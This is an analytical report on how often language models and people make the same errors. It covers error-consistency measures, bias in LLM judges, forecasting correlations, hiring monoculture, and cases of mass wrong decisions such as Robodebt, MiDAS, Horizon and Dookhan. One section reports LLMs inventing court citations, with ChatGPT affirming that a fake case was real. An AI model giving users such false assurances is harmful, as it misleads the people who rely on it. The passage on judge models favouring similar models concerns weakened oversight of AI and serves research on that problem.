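Shared origins explain some of the overlap. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Comparing those two models' answers would have revealed almost none of the errors on questions that both missed.

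When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their shared errors. The estimates imply that this would rise to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate. An agency that buys its second model from another supplier may therefore gain little independence, particularly if both models are accurate.

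Models from the same company can also err in the same direction. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four LLMs assessed 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Both of Google's models were more lenient than the experts in judging whether a paper met the criteria for causation. The answers from OpenAI's two models were statistically indistinguishable from the experts'.

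Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, in which case comparing their answers would not expose the error. The measure leaves out how often both are wrong. If two models are wrong on the same 5% of claims and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, comparing their answers will miss errors in 3% of all claims. The measure is also no use for decisions with only two possible answers. If two models are both wrong about whether a claimant is eligible, they must have given the same answer, so every pair of models would score 100%.

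### A measure for yes-or-no decisions

Error consistency does work for such decisions. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain, it starts with the share of cases on which two deciders are both right or both wrong ($c_{\text{obs}}$). It then allows for the overlap that their accuracies, $a_1$ and $a_2$, would produce by chance:

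$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of a set of scans and a classifier on 80%. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 74% of the scans. If the actual figure is 84%, κ is 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38. A κ of zero means their errors overlap no more than chance predicts. κ equals the correlation r between their errors when the two are equally accurate, but it can't reach 1 when their accuracies differ. Here the maximum is about 0.62, because the classifier has to be wrong on some scans that the doctor gets right.

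A hospital could test whether machines' errors are more alike than people's by calculating κ for two doctors, for two classifiers and for a doctor paired with a classifier, all on the same scans. A 2026 comparison of this kind bears on how to combine human and machine judgement. Goel and colleagues mention a 2021 follow-up by Geirhos's group, which found early signs that classifiers trained on more data make mistakes more like people's.

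Error consistency treats two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a version that calculates how often two models would choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. They applied it to 130 LLMs, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found more overlap among more accurate models. Overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

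More recent tests on other tasks also found that models' errors overlap a good deal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine LLMs label about 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models attempted 500 calculation problems, and the correlations between models in which problems they got right ranged from 0.38 to 0.65.

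Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but an agency cannot know which model is right in a given case.

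Some reported correlations measure agreement between models, whether or not their answers are wrong. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models provided the information of about 1.6 independent evaluations, based on how much the number of "yes" answers varied between software packages. But models that are right also agree, so this method would count five perfect models as one independent evaluation.

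### Wrong answer keys and tempting options

Two models that give the same answer and are both marked wrong may not share a flaw, because the answer key could be wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with three wrong options, and the key is wrong on 50 questions. Two strong models give the true answer to all 50, so the test records 50 identical errors. Both models are actually wrong on another 50 questions, where they choose independently among the wrong options and agree on about 17. They therefore agree on about 67% of the 100 questions where both are marked wrong, although they have no tendency to choose the same wrong answer.

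Suppose two weaker models both know the true answer to only 30 of the 50 questions with bad keys. They are both actually wrong on 300 other questions and agree on 100 of those by chance. Their measured agreement is 130 out of 330, or 39%, ignoring the other 20 questions with bad keys. These invented figures show that bad keys could make agreement rise with accuracy, which is the trend both large studies found. Bad keys might also explain some of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong. About half of those mistakes came from calling something a contradiction when the key did not, and the people who wrote the key may have used a different threshold for contradiction.

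Tempting wrong options also create agreement. Test writers include them on purpose, and people choose them too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that more accurate models may tend to choose those. Goel and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, because its chance level is calculated as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options.

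*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that accounts for tempting wrong answers. For each question, it estimates how often two wrong answers from other models coincide, then compares each pair of models with that figure. Two models therefore don't look unusually similar if they choose the same tempting option as all the others. However, this baseline also removes any error that LLMs in general share, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. Researchers need people's answers to the same questions to distinguish errors caused by a tempting question from those caused by a flaw common to LLMs.

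Two models may give the same answer and be marked wrong either because the answer key is mistaken or because a wrong option is tempting. The difference matters to a claimant. If the key is mistaken, the models made no error and nobody would have been harmed, but a tempting option produces a real error, and real cases can mislead in the same way. For example, a claim may look like a routine refusal until the reader notices an exemption. If both models miss the exemption, the claimant may be wrongly refused, even though the mistake is understandable.

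### When one model marks another's answers

Shared errors also distort testing, because developers often use one LLM to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and the judge on 85%, and both are right on 68%. Both are then wrong on 13%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge will accept the 68% that both got right and another 7.8% that are wrong, for a total of 75.8%. The model would then appear to be wrong on about 24% of questions, when the real figure is 30%.

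Goel and colleagues had nine judge models decide whether written answers from 39 models were correct. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across all the judges, models got higher marks when their errors resembled the judge's, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. An agency can limit the harm from this bias by having people check a sample of the judge's marks.

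### Forecasts that share an outcome

The highest correlation between different companies' models comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, for the probabilities of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

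That conclusion doesn't follow, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) is the same for every forecaster. Suppose half of the events happen, so that the variance of the outcome is 0.25. Two people who know nothing about the events pick probabilities independently, with a variance of 0.04. The variance of each person's error is 0.29, and 0.25 of it comes from the outcome they share. The correlation between their errors is therefore

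$$r = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86$$

which is higher than for any pair of Spiro's models. Skill doesn't remove the problem. If two forecasters both give the exact chance of every event, their errors are identical and r is 1, even though neither has made a mistake.

A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so the two guessers' correlation would be about zero. Spiro doesn't report these correlations. The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias, because all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

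Spiro also states that the correlation is three to five times as high as among people, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), a paper about averaging people's judgements of facts such as next quarter's unemployment rate. Spiro doesn't say which measure the range refers to, and a correlation between errors in numerical estimates isn't comparable with one between errors on yes-or-no events.

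*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an earlier draft of that paper, gives some idea of how far people's errors overlap. It compared the error in a group's average estimate with the error of its average member. The group's error was 37% smaller in laboratory tasks, such as guessing temperatures and prices, and 21% smaller for professional economists' forecasts. For a large group of equally skilled people with normally distributed errors, the error of the average is typically √r times that of an individual, where r is the correlation between two people's errors. On that assumption, r is about 0.4 (0.63²) in the laboratory and about 0.6 (0.79²) among the economists.

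These are rough estimates, and the economists' figure also includes shared surprises, such as a recession that nobody foresaw. But both are well above 0.3, and the higher one is close to the 0.59 that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found between different LLMs. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) analyses forecasts from the same survey of economists, partly with a model in which all errors are equally correlated, and finds that each added forecaster helps less as the group grows.

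Spiro also looked for signs that LLMs had learned people's biases or passed their own on to people. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Metaculus forecasters overestimated most on largely the same topics as the LLMs later did (r = 0.87). On technology, both overestimated by about 25 points. After the release, the resemblance between forecasters and LLMs disappeared. Neither result is reliable, because there were only five topics, with as few as six questions per topic in the later period. Some of the resemblance could also arise because people's and models' forecasts were compared with the same outcomes. On 179 questions that were open before and after the release, forecasters moved towards the LLMs' views no more than the emerging facts would explain, but Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

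### Scatter and shared error among people

Noise audits, in which several professionals judge the same cases, show how widely people can differ. At an insurance company that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in *Noise*, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55%.

The scatter in the book's sentencing study makes a very high correlation between judges' errors unlikely. If sentences are roughly normally distributed around the typical sentence for a case, the average gap of 3.5 years between two judges implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. For the judges' errors to correlate at 0.6, the errors in the typical sentences would need a standard deviation of about 3.8 years across cases, which would be a very large shared error. A noise audit can't rule this out, because nobody knows the right sentences.

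In *Predicting Experimental Results Who Knows What*, 208 academic experts predicted the results of 15 versions of an experiment, and their forecasts were checked against the actual results. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters, so much of their error must have cancelled out in the averaging.

Training and guidelines make people's judgments more consistent, but they can replace separate errors with a common one. If a guideline sets the threshold for a scan too high, doctors who follow it will all miss the same patients. A hospital doctor who copies a diagnosis from a referral letter makes one opinion look like two. Forecasters can see each other's published predictions and may move towards them. People can also make the same mistakes without contact with each other, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and as did the physicians whose handwritten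 notes Song and colleagues checked for omissions.

In the study of breast cancer papers, three experts assessed each paper, and at least two of them gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions. That figure overstates their agreement, because at least two of three people must agree on any question with two possible answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure that adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.34, though the researchers considered it too sensitive to a single differing response. Neither figure measures how often the experts were wrong on the same questions.

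These results don't show that models' errors coincide more than people's in general. The clearest difference is that a second run of the same model will usually repeat the first run's error, whereas a second caseworker may well judge the claim differently. Few of these studies gave people and models the same cases, so it is still unclear how much checking with a different model helps compared with checking with a different person.

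### One algorithm in many institutions

Most research on shared algorithms concerns hiring. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that employers who all use the same algorithm can end up with worse staff overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their own separate judgements. A good candidate whom one employer underrates can normally try another, but employers who share a ranking all underrate the same people.

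In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied systemic exclusion, in which every employer rejects the same person, and proposed that algorithms with shared components are more likely to produce it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) similarly argues that employers that buy from the same vendor may each comply with discrimination law while their combined decisions shut some applicants out of work.

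Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate employers screening applicants with LLMs. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its LLM rated highest. If 20 employers had instead ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. If all 20 had used the same LLM, 75% would have received none. With 20 different LLMs, about 20% received none, far fewer than with a shared LLM but far more than with random ranking. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

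Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on that study, pointed out in 2024 that employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill. If they all reject the same people, they must also want the same people, and an applicant with several offers can choose the best one. About as many people find work as when employers choose differently, and on average they get jobs they prefer. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. On average, successful applicants got the jobs they liked best when every employer used the same LLM, but that average excludes the applicants who got no job.

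Sharing an LLM also reduced the advantage of applying widely. When employers chose at random, someone who applied for all 30 jobs was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied for one. When all employers used the same LLM, they were about twice as likely, which helps people who don't have time to make 30 applications. Among employers using LLMs, those who shared a randomly chosen model did worst. Employers did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, evidently because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

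Two theoretical papers also question how harmful shared algorithms are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare that a hiring market can lose and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave in markets that fit its model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes systemic exclusion more likely, but gives more weight to the objection that a single algorithm loses information that several different ones would provide.

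The case for shared algorithms in hiring depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and benefits decisions have no such limit. If an agency wrongly refuses a claimant, the money doesn't go to somebody else who qualifies, so nobody's gain offsets her loss. She can't apply to another agency, only appeal, and if the appeals office uses the same model, or a different one with similar errors, it is likely to refuse her again.

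## Cases in which one faulty process produced thousands of wrong decisions

Governments have put thousands of real people in much the same position as the hypothetical claimant who loses her appeal because the appeals office repeats the agency's mistake. Three of the best-documented cases involved software: a debt-recovery scheme in Australia, a fraud-detection system in Michigan and the British Post Office's accounting system. All three used conventional programs, so they are only indirect evidence about trained classifiers and LLMs. In a fourth case, in Massachusetts, one chemist was the common cause of the wrong decisions.

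### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it believed people had received in error. The scheme covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry by the financial regulator APRA. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. The scheme divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

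Suppose a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights, earns nothing in that time, and then works for the other 13 at $2,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 in a fortnight. (These figures are invented.) She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight for which she claimed. Her supposed debt is

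$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = \$5{,}525$$

The figure would have been right if she had earned $1,000 in each of those fortnights and reported none of it. Averaging gives wrong results when earnings are uneven, as they often are for people who need benefits for only part of a year. An expert who examined the method for the inquiry called it "completely flawed" in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He singled out students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

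The government wrote to people whose figures didn't match and asked them to explain. If they didn't, it could raise a debt from the average alone. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010 to prove she owed nothing. Some people couldn't respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

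The government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. *Accountability and justice* reports that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000, perhaps because it counted people the scheme affected in other ways.

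Government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality in 2014, before it started, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, remarked on how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was lawful (preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). She also criticised Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, for failing to look properly into income averaging (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). Morrison rejected the findings against him.

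Members of the administrative appeals tribunal struck down numerous debts based on averaging. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department chose not to appeal to the level whose decisions were public. Each successful claimant therefore had her own debt cancelled, while the department kept using the same method on everyone else.

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government waited until November 2019 to stop raising debts on averaged income alone, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. By then the government was losing a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it reduced to zero every debt that involved averaging and settled a class action. It agreed to refund more than A$720 million, drop A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 for each of the 400,000 people covered.

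The inquiry later uncovered evidence that reopened the class action. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring the total cost of repayment and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

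Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013, a system that searched for cases in which a claimant's information differed from an employer's. Steve Gray, a lawyer who represented claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system then issued a fraud finding "without any human intervention". The agency recorded more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest.

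An employer and a claimant can honestly give different dates or reasons for the end of a job, so a mismatch isn't proof of fraud. The agency sent many claimants questions through an online account, and failing to answer could lead to a fraud finding. But MiDAS reviewed claims from as early as 2007, Government Technology reports, and somebody who had found work years before had little reason to check that account. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

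The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, after Gray and other lawyers had complained and claimants had begun to sue. Members of Congress also pressed it to review its old cases. When the first results appeared in late 2016, the agency had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud. It found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

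That 93% is the share of reviewed fraud findings that were wrong, not of all unemployment claims. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid, since overpayment can happen without fraud.

The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which the computer had identified possible fraud but staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have prevented some wrong findings, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones. Even a careful reviewer is likely to reach the same wrong answer as the computer if she starts from the same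 averaged wage.

In August 2017, the agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 (70%) and promised to refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). An error rate based on successful appeals would have excluded all 44,000.

Refunds didn't cover other losses, such as those of people who went into debt when the agency took their wages or tax refunds. According to the University of Michigan (2024), a separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement almost nine years after the claimants sued. In an earlier agreement, from February 2017, the agency committed to its new practice of having people decide fraud cases.

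### Horizon

The Post Office used Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu, to keep its branches' accounts. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall the Post Office held them responsible for. If a fault made the system record a £1,000 cash delivery twice, the branch would appear to be £1,000 short even though nobody had taken any money.

Between 1999 and 2015, the courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). That is about 56 a year. The previous 11 years had only 90 such convictions, about eight a year, and most of those came after an early version of Horizon was in use. Post Office managers could have asked why so many subpostmasters had apparently become dishonest at once, but they kept defending the system as robust.

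Subpostmasters complained from the start. Many told the public inquiry that when they phoned the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls, staff said nobody else was having the problem. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories. In 2012 the Post Office hired forensic accountants, Second Sight, whose reports raised doubts about the system and the prosecutions. The Post Office disputed their conclusions and ended their work in 2015.

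A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, then sued. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. In May 2024, after a television drama made the scandal front-page news, Parliament quashed most of the rest in a single Act. By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,300 claimants.

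The Act excludes two groups whose cases were still unresolved in 2026. The first is the group of about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted over benefits fraud. Flinders (2026) reported in *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* that the department's review of those cases was still unfinished in July. The second is people whose convictions were based on Capture, an earlier accounting program supplied by the Post Office. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned on the issue, told the House of Lords in March that there were probably fewer than 30 such cases. The first Capture case has gone to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office is opposing it. The woman who was convicted has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

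### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, as the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. Parliament repealed that section on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. The repeal took effect in 2000, before most of the Horizon prosecutions.

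In theory a defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But subpostmasters weren't computer experts or forensic accountants, and the records they needed belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes rebuttal as so difficult that it bordered on oppressive. It gives the example of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon at her trial and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

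The presumption can mislead a court even when a system is right almost all the time. Suppose that in one year, across 10,000 branches, 50 subpostmasters steal and a software fault creates a false shortfall at another 50 branches. The software worked correctly at 99.5% of branches, but half of the 100 subpostmasters with shortfalls are innocent. A court needs to know how reliable the software is in cases like the one before it, and the software's general reliability is a poor guide to that.

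Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, responded that the presumption shifts the burden onto the defendant. The ministry worried that having to prove that every device was working could delay trials. In February 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE supported an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

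Ministers preferred to change the rules of procedure. In the Lords debate on 10 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one speaker objected that this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could challenge a system without access to it.

In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for consultation with the peers who had spoken. The draft is meant to promote compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. Members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case, according to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). Their concern was reasonable, because phone records and till receipts also come from computers. The rules the committee signed in June, most of which came into force on 5 October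 2026, contain nothing on computer evidence, and the presumption remains.

Other countries are also revising their rules. In August 2026 both houses of India's parliament passed a bill on bank records. Under the bill, a digital record is admissible only if the system was working properly or any malfunction didn't affect the record's accuracy, according to Hindustan Times' *Case involving bank records?* (2026). In the United States, a committee considering a new rule on machine-generated evidence decided in May to study it further before recommending any action, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

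### One chemist

Annie Dookhan tested suspected drugs for the Massachusetts state laboratory in Boston from 2003. She later admitted that she had identified some samples by looking at them instead of testing them, a practice known as dry-labbing. The laboratory required a second chemist to confirm each result with an instrument, which should have caught such errors. But Dookhan also admitted contaminating some samples so that the second test would match her result, which meant the two results were not independent.

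Her colleagues had reason to suspect her, because she reported far more results than anyone else and one colleague hardly ever saw her at a microscope. In 2010 a supervisor checked her paperwork and found nothing wrong, but didn't retest any samples. The laboratory took her off testing in June 2011, after she removed 90 samples from the evidence room without authorisation. The full extent of her misconduct emerged only when the police questioned her in 2012. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a prison sentence of three to five years.

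In January 2017 the state's highest court, in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District*, declined to dismiss all the remaining cases at once. It gave prosecutors 90 days to decide which convictions they could still defend without Dookhan's work. They kept a few hundred, and in April the court dismissed 21,587 cases. Massachusetts agreed in 2022 to pay up to $14 million to refund fines and fees to Dookhan's victims and those of a second chemist, Sonja Farak, who had used drugs from the laboratory where she worked.

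Nobody knows how many of Dookhan's results were wrong. Many of the defendants had pleaded guilty, and many samples probably contained the drug she reported. The courts dismissed the convictions because they could no longer trust her work, so the number of dismissals isn't comparable with the 20,965 fraud findings that Michigan reviewed and found to be wrong.

Her case shows that a person, as well as software, can be a common cause on this scale, though she took much longer than MiDAS to reach it. The dismissed cases average about 240 for each month she worked as a tester, while MiDAS produced about 2,400 fraud findings a month. Even a dishonest or careless official can work only so many hours, and she reached 240 a month only by skipping much of the work.

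### Invented citations in court

Invented legal citations follow a very different pattern. Lawyers and people who represent themselves have filed court papers, drafted with LLMs, that cite cases that don't exist. The invented cases differ from one filing to the next, so they can't be traced to a single faulty record.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by November 2025, and he was adding several a day, so the total is probably much higher now. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision.

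Opponents find many of these errors because they look up the cases cited against them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which led to the $5,000 fine mentioned earlier, the airline's lawyers couldn't find several of the decisions and told the judge. He ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they submitted texts that ChatGPT had written. The judge then checked with the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of the cases, and its clerk had no record of it. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was.

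Judges find some fabricated citations themselves. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge who was overseeing part of the case found some of the cited authorities persuasive, looked them up, and discovered that they didn't exist. He wrote that he had nearly included the material in an order. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. It fined the lawyer $10,000 but didn't award the other side any legal costs, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

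Invented case citations sometimes go unnoticed at first. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge issued an order in a divorce case that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the appeals court cancelled the order.

An invented case in a filing is unusually easy to expose, because anybody with a legal database can search for it in a minute and the opponent has a strong reason to do so. A real case cited for something the court never said is harder to notice, because somebody has to read the decision.

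### Why so many people suffered before anyone intervened

People who received a Robodebt letter or had a Horizon shortfall were much worse placed to spot an error than a lawyer reading an opponent's brief. They could see only their own case, and nothing in it showed whether they or the system was at fault. A subpostmaster with an unexplained £1,000 shortfall might well wonder whether he had miscounted. If he had known that hundreds of branches had similar shortfalls, he would have had good reason to blame the software. The organisations that ran these systems could see the pattern across cases, but they also had the most to lose by admitting a fault.

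All three software cases also put the burden of proof on the accused. An agency that claims a debt should normally have to prove it, but Robodebt and MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as evidence against them. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find payslips that were several years old, and in Michigan they may not have known about the accusation. Errors therefore made little work for the government. If officials had had to contact an employer and obtain records before sending each demand, they would have found many of the errors.

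People can benefit from similar presumptions. For years, Massachusetts prosecutors could prove what a substance was with a signed laboratory certificate, without calling the chemist to testify. The US Supreme Court ended this in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) by holding that defendants have a right to question the analyst. By then, Dookhan had been working for more than five years. Officials may defer to software partly because of automation bias, but the certificates suggest that courts will also trust a person if the result looks technical and is hard to check.

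These four cases are all notorious scandals, so they can't show how often a fault shared across many decisions goes undetected, or whether software is the usual cause. A fault that an agency found in its first week would probably not have led to a public inquiry.

### What the software did and what officials chose

In the first section's formula, harm depends on the number of cases, the error rate, the catch rate and the damage done by each surviving error. The formula helps to separate the software's contribution from that of the people in charge. Software made it possible to process a very large number of cases. In Horizon's case it also introduced errors of its own, which neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office intended.

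Robodebt is different, because the program did what officials had asked. Staff had sometimes used averaging before 2015, and a clerk doing it by hand would have produced the same false debt for the student. Officials chose to rely on averaging without other evidence and to keep using it after tribunals had rejected it. In Michigan, officials chose to treat mismatches as fraud and to let the system issue findings that no person had checked. The state had adopted MiDAS partly to raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan. Gray, who later became director of the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people who received benefits was no accident and had been "baked into the system".

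The harm from each error also depended on how officials responded. A false shortfall in Horizon would have been a nuisance if the Post Office had investigated it and written it off. It did far greater harm when the Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted, without telling defendants what it knew about faults. Some lawyers therefore argue that proper disclosure would have prevented the convictions even with the presumption in place. That is plausible for faults the Post Office already knew about, but disclosure wouldn't have helped a defendant whose shortfall came from an undiscovered bug.

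The software was more than a tool because it removed an obstacle to accusing 433,000 people. To do that by hand, the government would have needed many more staff, some of whom would probably have refused or asked awkward questions.

### One repair for everyone

One advantage of a shared fault is that an agency can correct it for everyone at once. When the Australian government accepted that averaging couldn't prove a debt, it could search its records for debts based on averaging and cancel them all, without working out what each person had actually earned. Michigan could list everyone who had received a fraud penalty, and Massachusetts prosecutors could list the cases in which Dookhan had tested the evidence.

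Scattered human errors usually have to be found one at a time. If 100 caseworkers each misread a few files for different reasons, correcting one decision doesn't help to find the next. Invented citations in legal filings also have to be found individually. A developer can make a new model less likely to invent cases, but that doesn't identify the old filings that contain them.

In practice, mass repair came late.

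| Case | Early doubts | Faulty process stopped | Mass correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2014, government lawyers | November 2019 | 2020 |
| MiDAS | 2015, claimants' lawyers | August 2015 | 2017 |
| Horizon | 2009, press reports | about 2015, when prosecutions ended | May 2024 |
| Dookhan | 2010, colleagues | June 2011 | April 2017 |

MiDAS had the shortest delay between doubts and correction, at about two years, and Horizon the longest, at about 15. Organisations may delay partly because admitting a fault would mean correcting every decision it affected. A department that loses one appeal has to cancel one debt, but if it accepts the reasoning behind the decision, it may owe refunds to hundreds of thousands of people. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon.

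Correcting decisions in bulk is also imprecise. When Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions together, ministers accepted that it would clear some people who had stolen. They judged this better than making hundreds of innocent people wait for separate appeals. Michigan instead reviewed its cases individually, which let it uphold about 30% of the penalties.

Finally, investigating a faulty process requires someone to have kept the records. When campaigners first raised the Capture cases, the Post Office said it had no information about the program, and the campaigners had to piece together how it worked from what former users could provide.

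## Auditing automated decisions

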